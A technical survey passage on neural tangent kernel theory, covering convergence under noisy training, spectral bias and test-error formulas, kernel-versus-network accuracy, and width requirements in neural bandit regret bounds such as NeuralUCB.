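The calculation also suggests that the earlier bound of Arora and colleagues on the initial kernel is especially loose for deep networks. By this calculation, a relative error of ε in the squared length requires about 5L/ε² units per layer, or 50,000 for L = 100 and ε = 0.1. Their bound gives 10¹⁶ for the same values, before multiplying by its logarithmic factor and constant. However, their bound covers the entire kernel and holds with high probability, while this estimate covers only a single variance.

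### Training with noise and regularisation

In all the finite-width proofs above, the weights stay near some fixed point, usually their initial values. Tsipory and colleagues (2026) prove convergence without this condition for a form of training called Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to gradient flow. Let ℓ̄ be the loss ℓ divided by n. The weights follow

dθ = −∇ℓ̄(θ) dt − (1/β) Λθ dt + √(2/β) dB,

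where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk, and a larger β means less noise. The middle term comes from a penalty on large weights, and Λ contains the inverse of each weight's initial variance.

The proof depends on this choice of penalty. Without the loss, the noise spreads the weights out exactly as fast as the penalty pulls them in, so their distribution stays the same while new random values gradually replace the original ones. With the loss, the distribution that stays the same under training is the initial one multiplied by e^(−βℓ̄) and rescaled to total probability 1. It favours weights with low loss but otherwise resembles the initial distribution.

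A form of the second law of thermodynamics states that the weights' distribution never moves further away from this unchanging distribution. Tsipory and colleagues use it to bound how much more likely any event can become during training. For any α > 1, an event that has probability p at the start has probability at most

C p^((α − 1)/α)

at any later time, where C depends on α, β and the initial loss. To keep C moderate, one has to choose α − 1 of order 1/β, and the bound becomes roughly p^(1/β).

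The proof needs to bound the probability that the empirical kernel matrix has too small an eigenvalue. The improved eigenvalue bound from the previous section shows that this probability is about e^(−m/n) at the start, up to constants and logarithms. During training it is therefore at most about e^(−m/(βn)), which is small when m is well above βn. So at any given time the kernel matrix is very likely to be well conditioned, even if the weights are far from their initial values.

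The rest of the argument resembles the one for gradient flow. The expected loss falls at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue bound, while the noise and the penalty push it up by a bounded amount. It therefore decays exponentially to a positive floor. Under the NTK parameterisation and with well-separated data, the floor is of order

β e^(−cm/(βn log n)) + n²/β.

The exponential term covers the rare cases of a badly conditioned kernel, and n²/β comes from the noise and the penalty. To bring the floor down to 0.01 with n = 1,000, β has to be about 10⁸ and the width more than 10¹¹, apart from constants and logarithms. For one hidden layer without the factor 1/√m in the output, and with correspondingly smaller initial weights, the noise term is n/β, which lowers the required β to about 10⁵ and the width to more than 10⁸. In general the theorem requires widths of order n² or n³, so it does not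 improve on the width requirements of the best noiseless results. Its contribution is a convergence speed that does not depend on the noise level, whereas in many other analyses of Langevin dynamics convergence becomes exponentially slow as the noise falls.

Like the eigenvalue bound behind it, the theorem covers deep networks but excludes ReLU, though only the last hidden layer needs a bounded activation function. It assumes infinitely small time steps and noise that is the same in all directions, unlike the noise from random batches. The floor remains as long as the noise continues. For one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues remove it by switching the noise off after a while and continuing with gradient flow. The loss then tends to zero with high probability if it was low enough at the switch. This last stage again relies on the weights staying near their starting point, which is now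 where the noisy training ended.

An optimisation theorem that allows arbitrary labels can only hold if the noise is low enough that β is at least of order n. Itamar Harel and colleagues proved in 2025 that networks trained with β well below n have nearly the same loss on training data as on new data. With random labels, the loss on new data cannot be low, so the training loss cannot be low either.

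The method also fails under scalings that let infinitely wide networks learn features, such as μP. These scalings shrink the initial output by a factor of √m, and the penalty then adds a term to the floor that is small only if β is at least of order nm. But the argument already requires m to be at least of order βn, so the two conditions contradict each other.

### A well-conditioned kernel and a constant kernel

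Descriptions of the kernel regime often merge two claims that are separate in the noisy proof. The first is that the kernel stays well conditioned during training, meaning that its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive bound. The second is that the kernel stays constant, meaning that all its values stay close to those at the start. Du and colleagues prove the first claim using a weak form of the second, but neither implies the other in general.

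The network with a single hidden unit from the opening section has a well-conditioned kernel that is far from constant. The kernel grows a hundredfold and never falls below its initial value, so the error shrinks at least as fast as it would if the kernel stayed frozen at that value. On the hexagon from the previous section, a very wide bias-free network with one hidden layer has a kernel matrix that is nearly constant but nearly singular.

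A positive lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues is enough to prove that the training error goes to zero, and it gives a minimum rate. Calculating how fast each component of the error actually shrinks, or what the network predicts at new inputs, requires the kernel's values throughout training. A constant kernel is the simplest case in which these values are known in advance.

A very wide network's kernel can stay nearly constant even when its weights change. If one replaces all the weights with fresh random draws, the gradients point in entirely new directions, but their inner products stay almost the same by the law of large numbers. The large changes in gradient direction that Tsipory and colleagues measured under noise therefore show that the weights moved, but are weaker evidence that the kernel changed.

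The same reasoning applies to their theorem. If the width grows while n and β stay fixed, any single kernel value becomes very unlikely to start far from its limit, and the bound on probabilities keeps such a deviation unlikely at every later time. In that limit the kernel is nearly constant, even though the weights are not confined near their initial values. At the smaller widths that the theorem allows, the eigenvalue bound still holds, but the proof does not show that the whole matrix stays close to its initial value.

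## Predicting training speed and test error

When a wide network follows its limiting kernel, the eigenvalues of H and the components of the targets along the eigenvectors of H determine the training error throughout training. The same quantities, computed over the input distribution instead of the training set, predict the average error on new inputs.

### One rate for each eigenvector

The error component along an eigenvector vᵢ of H with eigenvalue λᵢ shrinks as e^(−λᵢt). For the two inputs 60 degrees apart and a network with one hidden layer, the eigenvalue is 2.942 for the average of the two labels and 1.058 for their difference, so the network learns the average about 2.8 times faster.

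With targets 1 and 0 and an output that starts at zero, the predictions are

u₁ = 1 − ½(e^(−2.942t) + e^(−1.058t)),  u₂ = ½(e^(−1.058t) − e^(−2.942t)).

The second prediction starts at its target, 0, but rises to 0.18 by time 0.54 before falling back. Early training on the first input also raises the prediction on the second, and the slower component then undoes this.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for finite networks. They train only the hidden weights, in steps of size η, and start from small weights. After k steps the training error |u − y| is then

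√(Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵏ (vᵢ·y)²),

up to a small error ε. The theorem needs a width of order n⁸/λ₀⁴, leaving out ε and the failure probability, whereas convergence alone needs n⁶/λ₀⁴. Without the output weights' contribution, the two eigenvalues at 60 degrees are 2/3 and 1/3, so in their setting the average is only twice as fast as the difference.

Experiments in 2017 had shown that networks fit random labels as well as true ones, but more slowly. The formula explains this difference in speed, which a bound based on λ₀ alone cannot do because it is the same for all labels. On pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, Arora and colleagues found that true labels lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, whereas random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors. Training was slowest when they used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels.

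### Why smooth functions come first

The eigenvectors of H with large eigenvalues usually vary slowly from one input to the next. Multiplying a list of values by H replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values at all the inputs, with the largest weights on nearby inputs. Slowly varying values add up in this sum, while the positive and negative values of a fast oscillation cancel.

On a circle with evenly spread inputs, the eigenvectors are waves, and their eigenvalues are close to nμ, where μ depends only on the kernel and the number of periods. For the one-hidden-layer kernel Θ₁, a Fourier integral gives these values:

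| Periods around the circle | μ | Time to halve the error with 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.608 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.0171 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.0034 | 2.0 |

When the number of periods k is odd and at least three, μ is zero, as in the hexagon example. For large even k, μ is about 0.2/k², so doubling the frequency quadruples the training time. The slowdown is much steeper in more dimensions. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) shows that on the sphere in d dimensions the eigenvalue falls like k^(−d), where k is now the degree of the spherical harmonic. In 10 dimensions, doubling a high frequency multiplies the training time by about 1,000.

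This preference for slowly varying functions is called spectral bias. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) explains it using polynomial regression, where it also appears. When there are more coefficients than data points, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest coefficients that fit the data. On the interval from −1 to 1, the standard Legendre polynomial of degree 10 has a mean square of 1/21, so it needs a coefficient about 4.6 times as large as the constant polynomial needs to produce a function of the same size. Gradient descent therefore fits what it can with low degrees and uses high degrees for the remainder. Scaling the polynomials differently would change this preference, just as changing the architecture changes the eigenvalues of the NTK.

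### Stopping early

Noise in the labels, like random labels, spreads evenly over the eigenvectors. By time t the network has fitted a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the component with eigenvalue λ, which is nearly all of it if λ is well above 1/t and very little if λ is well below. If the true function is smooth, the network therefore learns most of it before fitting much of the noise, which is the argument for early stopping.

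With 100 inputs on the circle, a network stopped at time 1 has learned essentially all of any component with up to two periods, 82% of a component with four periods and 29% of one with eight. It has also fitted about 7% of the noise variance, compared with 52% if it were trained to the end. The remaining noise is at odd frequencies that this network cannot represent.

Ridge regularisation fits a fraction λ/(λ + r) of each component, which has much the same effect as early stopping. With r = 1/t, a component with λ = r is 50% fitted under ridge and 63% fitted under early stopping. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) uses this similarity to explain a finding by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues that a network's test error early in training hardly depends on the number of training examples.

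Averaging the loss over the training set divides every rate by n, so a component of the target has a rate of about μ whatever the size of the dataset. Adding data therefore changes little until training has gone on long enough to fit the examples individually. After that, more data reduces the test error, but more training does not. When Simon and colleagues ran kernel regression on MNIST, the error curves for different dataset sizes separated close to the predicted times and looked much like those of a residual network on CIFAR-10.

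### A bound from the labels

Arora and colleagues also bound the error on new inputs. For a loss between 0 and 1 that never changes faster than the prediction does, the expected loss of the trained network is at most

√(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n),

plus a term of order √(log(n/(λ₀δ))/n), where δ is the failure probability. The bound requires small initial weights and a very wide network, but the width does not appear in it.

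The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y, which also set the margin in the previous section, is the squared distance that the weights of the linearised network travel. Written in eigenvectors, it is

yᵀH⁻¹y = Σᵢ (vᵢ·y)²/λᵢ,

so labels along small eigenvalues require long journeys. Networks whose weights lie within a distance B of their start form a limited class of functions. The average correlation that the best function in this class can reach with random ±1 labels, known as its Rademacher complexity, is at most about B/√(2n). A standard theorem bounds the gap between training and test loss by twice this complexity, which gives the formula.

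For a linear target β·x with |β| = 1, Arora and colleagues prove that yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9, however many training examples there are. The main term of the bound is then at most √(18/n), which is 0.1 with 1,800 examples. Similar results hold for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

For random ±1 labels, the average of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of 1/λᵢ over the eigenvalues λᵢ of H. The eigenvalues of this H average ½, so the sum is at least 2n and the main term of the bound is typically 2 or more. Since the loss never exceeds 1, the bound is then uninformative, which is correct because random labels can't be predicted.

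In 2019 Arora and colleagues tested the formula on two classes each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, replacing a growing share of the labels with random ones. The bound's main term rose almost in step with the test error, so it is useful for comparing labelings of the same inputs before training a network. It is less useful for predicting the error itself, because a few examples can dominate the term. For example, if 10,000 inputs include two that are 1 degree apart, with labels 1 and −1, this pair alone makes yᵀH⁻¹y at least 700 and the main term at least 0.37, although a single wrong label may barely affect predictions elsewhere.

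### Test error on average

Another line of work, which Peter Sollich began around 2000, estimates the average test error over random training sets, whereas a bound has to hold for nearly every training set. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) derives a formula for this average for any kernel and input distribution, using the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. Simon and colleagues derived an equivalent formula with simpler algebra.

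The formula has four inputs: the number of training examples n, the variance s² of the label noise, the eigenvalues of the kernel and the coefficients of the target. The eigenvalues μᵢ and eigenfunctions φᵢ satisfy

E[k(x, x′) φᵢ(x′)] = μᵢ φᵢ(x),

where the average is over random inputs x′. They take the place of the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of H, divided by n. The target is Σᵢ vᵢφᵢ(x), with each φᵢ scaled to have mean square 1.

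The calculation has three steps.

1. Find the threshold τ > 0 that solves n = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ) + r/τ, where r is the ridge.

2. Compute the learned fraction of each component, Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + τ). This is close to 1 for eigenvalues well above the threshold and close to 0 for those well below.

3. The expected squared error on new noisy labels is

E₀ · [Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)² vᵢ² + s²],  E₀ = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²).

The factor E₀ is always above 1 and measures how much the fit magnifies whatever it cannot learn. Without a ridge, the first step implies that the learned fractions add up to n, so each new example adds one unit of learning, divided among the components according to their eigenvalues. A kernel that learns some functions faster therefore has to learn others more slowly. Simon and colleagues prove that this sum is exactly n for any kernel and training set, but the rest of their derivation replaces the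 kernel's features with Gaussian ones.

With ten random inputs on the circle, the one-hidden-layer kernel and no noise or ridge, the threshold is about 0.0087 and E₀ is about 2.7. For a target of mean square 1, the formula gives an error of 0.007 if the target has two periods, 0.31 if it has four and 1.4 if it has eight. The eight-period error is higher than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, because the fit represents the fast wave as a combination of slower ones.

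Noise can also make more data harmful. If N eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, then Lᵢ = n/N for n below N, and the error without a ridge is

(1 − n/N)|v|² + s²/(1 − n/N).

With N = 100, |v|² = 1 and s² = 0.1, the error falls to 0.63 at 68 examples, then rises back to 1.1 at 90. It falls again beyond 100 examples, and this pattern is called double descent. If the kernel is scaled so that k(x, x) averages 1, a ridge equal to the noise variance removes the peak.

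Canatar and colleagues also explain why some tasks are easier than others for the same kernel. They compute the share of the target's squared coefficients that falls in the first few eigenfunctions and call it task-model alignment. The kernel has nearly the same eigenvalues for telling handwritten 0s from 1s as for telling 8s from 9s, but the labels of the first task are more concentrated in the leading eigenfunctions. The error on the first task fell faster with more data, as the formula predicts.

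In experiments from 2020 and 2021, the formula closely matched kernel regression on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with few examples. Simon and colleagues also found good agreement for trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial data and two-class image tasks, and in one experiment even at a width of 20. Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units on a linear target in 25 dimensions. It followed the formula up to a certain number of examples and then departed from it, which they attribute to the network's finite width.

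### From artificial to real data

For photographs, nobody knows the eigenfunctions in advance. The early tests estimated them from the kernel matrix of a large sample and used that sample's labels to find the coefficients. This method explains a learning curve more than it forecasts one, because it requires more labelled data than the training sets being studied contain.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, avoid computing the kernel matrix. They propose that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials, one for each principal direction of the data. Let γᵢ be the variance of the data along direction i. The eigenvalue of a product of total degree ℓ is a kernel-dependent coefficient c_ℓ times each γᵢ raised to the product's degree in direction i. For example, if γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.1,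 the linear function along the first direction has eigenvalue 0.2c₁, and the product of the two coordinates has eigenvalue 0.02c₂.

The approximation becomes exact for Gaussian data in two limits where the kernel varies slowly compared with the data. Photographs are not Gaussian, but the method predicted the learning curves of several kernels on CIFAR-5m (a large synthetic version of CIFAR-10), street-view house numbers and ImageNet. Estimating the target's coefficients still requires labels. The method is less accurate on MNIST than on CIFAR, and less accurate still on tabular data, because these simpler datasets are further from Gaussian. For the ReLU NTK, the data must also vary in many directions, so that most inputs have similar lengths.

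Karkada and colleagues also trained three-layer networks that learn features. These networks learned the polynomials in roughly the predicted order, but their training time grew as 1/√μ, rather than the 1/μ expected for a fixed kernel. Learning functions in the predicted order is therefore weak evidence that a network's kernel stays fixed.

The average-case theory implies that fully connected kernels need very many examples to learn complex functions in high dimensions. Canatar and colleagues find that for inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, learning all functions of degree k takes about as many examples as there are linearly independent functions of that degree, a number that grows as dᵏ. In 100 dimensions, there are 100 such functions of degree one, about 5,000 of degree two and 170,000 of degree three. Convolutional kernels can do better if the target depends on small patches of the input.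 *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) shows that infinitely wide convolutional networks can adapt to the size of these patches, so the number of examples they need can grow less steeply with the size of the whole image.

### How accurate the kernels were

The theory can predict a kernel's error well even when the kernel is a poor classifier. For this reason, in their 2019 paper on exact computation, Arora and colleagues compared convolutional kernels with finite networks of the same architecture on all of CIFAR-10. The networks had 1,024 channels per layer. The depths below count every layer, including the last.

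| Depth | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 65.5% | 80.9% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The 11-layer kernel with global average pooling reached 77.4% accuracy, ten percentage points higher than any earlier fixed kernel designed without the training data. The matching network scored 5.5 points higher than the kernel. Without pooling, the kernels were more accurate than the networks at small depths, but only the networks kept improving as depth increased.

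To make the comparison fair, Arora and colleagues switched off data augmentation, batch normalisation, dropout and weight decay, and trained the networks with squared loss and a fixed step size. The networks in the table are therefore weaker than those in practical use at the time. Each network's result is the best of three step sizes, which favours the networks because the kernel has no step size to choose. The shallowest network without pooling never fitted its training set completely, so we can infer little about the kernel from that network's worse result.

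Arora and colleagues conclude that finite width has benefits that the kernel analysis misses. Their comparison does not identify these benefits, because the networks differed from the kernels in two ways: they had finite width and they could change their features. According to the 2026 survey by Simon and colleagues, linearised networks, which do not learn features, often overestimate how much data a network needs. Later experiments have measured how this gap grows with dataset size.

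The kernels were more competitive on small datasets. Also in 2019, Sanjeev Arora, Simon Du and others trained a convolutional NTK and a 34-layer residual network on 10 to 640 images from CIFAR-10, and the NTK was more accurate by one to three percentage points. On small tabular datasets from the UCI repository, a classifier based on the fully connected NTK did slightly better on average than random forests, a strong standard method. With so few examples, a network has little information for learning better features than its initial ones.

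The advantage may not be specific to the NTK. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) cites tests on UCI and larger datasets in which a simple kernel of the form exp(−c|x − x′|^γ) slightly outperformed the NTK.

### Deep and shallow kernels

For γ = 1, this simple kernel is the Laplace kernel. Chen and Xu prove that on the sphere, it has the same reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) as the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth with biases. A kernel's RKHS is a space of functions, and a function with coefficients vᵢ belongs to it if Σᵢ vᵢ²/μᵢ is finite. *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* (2020) explains that this condition admits only functions that are smooth enough for the rate at which the eigenvalues fall.

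Bietti and Bach reach the same conclusion about depth from the shape of the kernel near ρ = 1, where two inputs coincide. If a kernel behaves there like a polynomial in t = 1 − ρ plus a multiple of t^ν, with ν not a whole number, its eigenvalues fall like k^(−d−2ν+1). (The behaviour near ρ = −1 can only change the constant or cancel the term for odd or even k.) For a ReLU network with L hidden layers, the kernel near ρ = 1 is approximately

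L + 1 − (L(L + 1)/2)(√2/π) t^½.

Depth changes the coefficient of t^½ but not the exponent ν = ½, so the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d) at every depth. The only exception is the set of odd frequencies that a bias-free network with one hidden layer cannot learn.

A function belongs to this space only if its derivatives up to order d/2 have finite mean square. For images of 784 pixels, this means derivatives up to order 392, and adding layers does not relax the requirement.

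By contrast, some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. That advantage comes from choosing the layers' weights to suit the function, but a fixed kernel leaves them at their random starting values. Bietti and Bach conclude that the kernel regime cannot explain the benefits of depth in fully connected networks.

Their result concerns how fast eigenvalues fall at high frequencies, so two kernels with the same function space can still give different errors on a finite dataset. Canatar and colleagues calculate that the eigenvalues of deeper ReLU kernels fall more slowly at low frequencies. The high-frequency part of these kernels acts like a larger ridge penalty while the network learns low-frequency functions, which can lower or raise test error depending on the noise.

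The result also doesn't apply to convolutional networks, where depth determines how large a patch of the image affects each unit. With pooling, increasing the depth from 3 to 11 layers raised the exact kernels' accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven percentage points. A fixed kernel can therefore capture some of the benefit of depth when the architecture reflects the structure of the data.

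## Using the kernel in guarantees for neural bandits

Some theorems about learning algorithms, including guarantees for neural bandits, use the kernel analysis as one step in a longer proof. The bandit guarantees need both a positive definite kernel matrix and a network wide enough to stay close to its linearisation. Both conditions are harder to meet than in ordinary regression because every round adds inputs to the matrix.

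### How NeuralUCB chooses

In a contextual bandit problem, an algorithm chooses one of K options in each of T rounds. It sees a feature vector (the context) for every option but receives a noisy reward only for the one it chooses. For example, a news site may show each visitor one of ten articles and learn only whether the visitor clicked on that one.

Let h(x) be the expected reward of context x, a number between 0 and 1. The regret is the total expected reward that the algorithm gives up over T rounds by not always choosing the best option. If the two options in a round have expected rewards 0.7 and 0.5, choosing the second adds 0.2 to the regret. Regret cannot exceed T, so a bound above T is uninformative. If a bound grows like √T, the average loss per round tends to zero.

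An algorithm that always picks the option with the highest predicted reward may never try one whose reward it underestimates. NeuralUCB (Zhou et al., 2020) therefore adds an uncertainty bonus to the network's prediction. Let φ(x) be the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, divided by √m to match the paper's scaling of the weights. Each round has four steps.

1. Give every option the score f(x) + γ√(φ(x)ᵀZ⁻¹φ(x)).
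2. Choose the option with the highest score and observe its reward.
3. Add φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ for the chosen option to the matrix Z, which starts as λI.
4. Retrain the network from its initial weights θ₀ on all rewards so far, with the penalty (mλ/2)|θ − θ₀|², and update γ.

Here λ is the regularisation strength, and γ controls how much the algorithm explores. The square root is the usual measure of uncertainty in ridge regression with features φ(x).

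In Zhou and colleagues' convention, the one-hidden-layer kernel matrix for two contexts 60 degrees apart has diagonal entries of 1.5 and off-diagonal entries of 0.776. With λ = 1 and frozen gradients, both contexts start with a bonus of 1.22γ. Choosing one context once lowers its bonus to 0.77γ. It also lowers the other context's bonus to 1.12γ, because the observed reward gives some information about both.

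### Where the smallest eigenvalue enters

Let H be the limiting kernel matrix of all TK contexts that appear over the T rounds, and let h be the list of their expected rewards. Zhou and colleagues assume H ⪰ λ₀I, which means that every eigenvalue of H is at least λ₀ > 0. They use this assumption to write the rewards as a linear function, to bound how far the weights must move, and to set a minimum width.

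Let G be the matrix whose columns are the vectors φ(x) of all the contexts at the initial weights. Then GᵀG is the empirical kernel matrix. If it lies within λ₀/2 of H, it is at least H/2 and has an inverse, so one can define

θ* = θ₀ + G(GᵀG)⁻¹h/√m.

Multiplying out gives ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ* − θ₀) = h(x) for every context on the list. Any reward function is therefore linear in the initial gradients on these contexts, however irregular it is elsewhere. The algorithm never computes θ*, which depends on unknown rewards and future contexts.

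The same formula shows how far θ* is from the start:

m|θ* − θ₀|² = hᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹h ≤ 2hᵀH⁻¹h.

NeuralUCB needs an upper bound S on √(2hᵀH⁻¹h) in advance, because γ depends on it. For two contexts with expected rewards 1 and 0, S has to be at least 1.35 if the contexts are 60 degrees apart and at least 18 if they are 1 degree apart.

Keeping S small can require a strong assumption about the reward function, although Zhou and colleagues describe their analysis as assuming only that the function is bounded. If h belongs to the kernel's RKHS, hᵀH⁻¹h stays below a fixed number for any T. But functions in the RKHS must have about d/2 derivatives, as the previous section explained. For other functions, hᵀH⁻¹h can be as large as TK/λ₀.

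The network must be wide enough for GᵀG to be close to H. It is close enough if each entry is within λ₀/(2TK) of the corresponding entry of H. By Arora and colleagues' bound on the initial kernel, this requires a width of order T⁴K⁴/λ₀⁴, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. For T = 1,000 rounds, K = 10 options and λ₀ = 0.1, that is about 10²⁰.

The proof also has to show that the trained network stays near its linearisation, but this part does not use λ₀. The penalty in step 4 keeps the weights within 2√(t/(mλ)) of θ₀ after t rounds, whereas the earlier stability proof relied on the error falling quickly.

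### Effective dimension and the regret bound

Once the rewards are linear in fixed features, the rest of the proof follows the theory of linear bandits, with extra terms for the approximation. With high probability, each score is at least the true expected reward, up to a small error. The regret of a round is then at most about twice the bonus of the chosen option.

Large bonuses cannot continue for long. If wₜ is the square root in the chosen option's score, step 3 multiplies the determinant of Z by exactly 1 + wₜ². The sum of log(1 + wₜ²) over all rounds is therefore the logarithm of the total growth in the determinant, which is at most about log det(I + H/λ). Zhou and colleagues divide this quantity by a logarithm and call the result the effective dimension:

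d̃ = log det(I + H/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The effective dimension d̃ roughly counts the eigenvalues of H that are large compared with λ. Suppose T = 1,000, K = 10, λ = 1, and H has ones on its diagonal. If ten eigenvalues equal 1,000 and the rest are negligible, d̃ is 7.5. If all 10,000 eigenvalues equal 1, d̃ is 753. For a linear kernel with context vectors of length 1, d̃ never exceeds the input dimension d.

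The theorem bounds the regret by a quantity of order

√T (d̃ + S√d̃),

up to logarithms, if λ and the noise level are constants. For a linear kernel with bounded S, this recovers the known rate d√T.

The constants matter at realistic horizons. In the case with ten large eigenvalues, if the rewards have mean square ¼ along those directions and the failure probability is 0.1, the theorem's bound after 1,000 rounds is about 7,100, even without the optimisation error. The regret cannot exceed 1,000 in that time. The bound falls below T only after slightly more than 100,000 rounds.

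### Contexts that recur

A context that appears in two rounds is a repeated input, so λ₀ = 0 and no finite width meets the theorem's requirement. This would happen if a news site offered the same article twice to visitors with the same features.

The problem comes from how the matrix is defined. Both copies of a repeated context have the same expected reward, so a linear function that is correct for one is correct for the other. A proof can therefore construct θ* and S from the distinct contexts alone and still count every repetition in the determinant.

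Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, do this for a fixed set of K options. Their H is a K by K matrix, and their effective dimension is

d̃ = log det(I + TH/λ) / log(1 + TK/λ).

The factor T accounts for the repetitions. If each option appears T times, the TK by TK matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as TH, so both definitions give the same d̃. For two options 60 degrees apart, with T = 1,000 and λ = 1, d̃ is 1.9. With K options, d̃ stays at or below about K, however long the algorithm runs.

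However, fixed options make the problem much easier. A standard bandit algorithm that ignores the features already has regret of order √(KT). Sun and colleagues' bound is of order d̃^(3/2)√T, which is smaller only if d̃ is below the cube root of K. With the 50 options in their experiments, d̃ would have to be below 3.7.

Nearly identical contexts cause a milder version of the problem. With one hidden layer, a single pair of contexts 1 degree apart makes the factor 1/λ₀⁴ in the required width more than 10¹⁰.

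### When the regret bound grows as fast as T

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Ban and colleagues, 2023) proves that the NeuralUCB bound can grow linearly in T. In the proof, an adversary fixes the contexts and rewards before the first round, choosing h so that its inner product with every eigenvector of H is at least some constant. Small eigenvalues then increase hᵀH⁻¹h and large ones increase d̃, so the bound is at least of order √K·T whatever the eigenvalues are.

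Deb and colleagues propose a vector at 45 degrees to every eigenvector as an example of such an h. No such vector exists when there are more than two contexts, because the squared cosines of its angles with the eigenvectors must add up to 1. The argument needs only the condition on the inner products, which they state in a remark.

NeuralUCB can perform well even when this bound fails. For instance, if all the options within each round have the same expected reward, every choice has zero regret, yet S and d̃ can be large.

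The bound can also fail without an adversary, because the proof requires λ₀ to be positive and d̃ to be small. If every eigenvalue is at least λ₀, then log det(I + H/λ) is at least TK log(1 + λ₀/λ), so the regret bound grows at least like T^1.5 when λ₀ stays constant as T grows. Deb and colleagues derive this for Neural Thompson Sampling, a related algorithm that draws random predictions instead of adding a bonus, but the same calculation applies to NeuralUCB. For T = 1,000, K = 10, λ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the main term of the bound exceeds T unless λ₀ is below about 0.002. At that value, the linear representation requires a width of order 5 × 10²⁶.

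When contexts are instead spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvalues of a ReLU kernel fall too slowly to give the logarithmic growth of d̃ with T that Zhou and colleagues mention for several special cases. On a circle, the eigenvalues from the previous section make log det(I + H) about √(TK) for one hidden layer. The main term of the regret bound is then about 1.5√K·T, which exceeds T at every horizon. The bound is worse in higher dimensions, because log det(I + H) grows like (TK)^((d−1)/d) in d dimensions. It is therefore informative only if contexts concentrate near a few directions or recur often.

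### An alternative without the effective dimension

Deb and colleagues avoid d̃ by using a method of Dylan Foster and Alexander Rakhlin that turns online regression into a bandit algorithm. Their algorithm NeuSquareCB predicts a loss for each option and is less likely to choose an option the further its predicted loss is above the lowest. With predicted losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and an exploration parameter of 100, the probabilities are about 90%, 8% and 2%. The regret bound is of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. A second algorithm, NeuFastCB, has a smaller bound when the best choices have a low total loss.

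The analysis requires a loss with a unique minimum, but the loss of a wide network does not have one. Deb and colleagues create one by adding a small random perturbation to the network's output. The perturbation has mean zero, and its size depends on how far the weights have moved.

Their theorems still assume a positive definite kernel matrix, but for the empirical kernel at initialization. The proof uses this assumption to show that some network with weights near their initial values fits all T observed outcomes, including their noise. No network can fit two different outcomes for the same context, so recurring contexts cause a more serious problem here than in NeuralUCB.

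NeuFastCB had lower regret than every earlier algorithm it was compared with on six classification datasets. But the theorem does not cover the networks in these experiments. The proof requires a smooth activation function and the perturbation, while the networks used ReLU and no perturbation. They also had only 100 hidden units.

### Published widths and the networks in the experiments

The regret proof of Zhou and colleagues requires a much larger width m than the linear representation does. Its last step leaves an approximation error of order m^(−1/6)T^(8/3). To keep this below a constant, m has to be of order T¹⁶.

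*Neural Logistic Bandits* (Bae and Lee, 2026) gives a width condition with the same power, T¹⁶, which is 10⁴⁸ for T = 1,000. The condition also divides this term by the seventh power of the initial regularisation strength, λ₀, but even λ₀ = 100 would only reduce it to 10³⁴. The paper's experiments used networks of width 20.

The table compares the highest power of T in three such conditions with the synthetic experiments in the same papers. It leaves out all other factors.

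| Paper | Power of T | Rounds | Value of the power | Width used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | T¹⁶ | 10,000 | 10⁶⁴ | 20 |
| Bae and Lee | T¹⁶ | 2,000 | 7 × 10⁵² | 20 |
| Sun and colleagues | T¹³ | 10,000 | 10⁵² | 20 |

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suspect that their width condition is far from tight. A better proof would probably lower these powers, but it could not make the linear representation hold in their synthetic experiments. Those experiments have 40,000 contexts, four per round, each with 20 features. For a one-hidden-layer network of width 20, the empirical kernel matrix has rank at most 20 × 20 = 400 (see the section on positive definiteness), so the initial gradients cannot represent most lists of 40,000 rewards.

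The algorithm in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. On MNIST, the network has 100 hidden units and 784,100 parameters, so Z would have about 6 × 10¹¹ entries. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept only its diagonal for their four real datasets. They also chose a constant γ by trial and error instead of using the formula.

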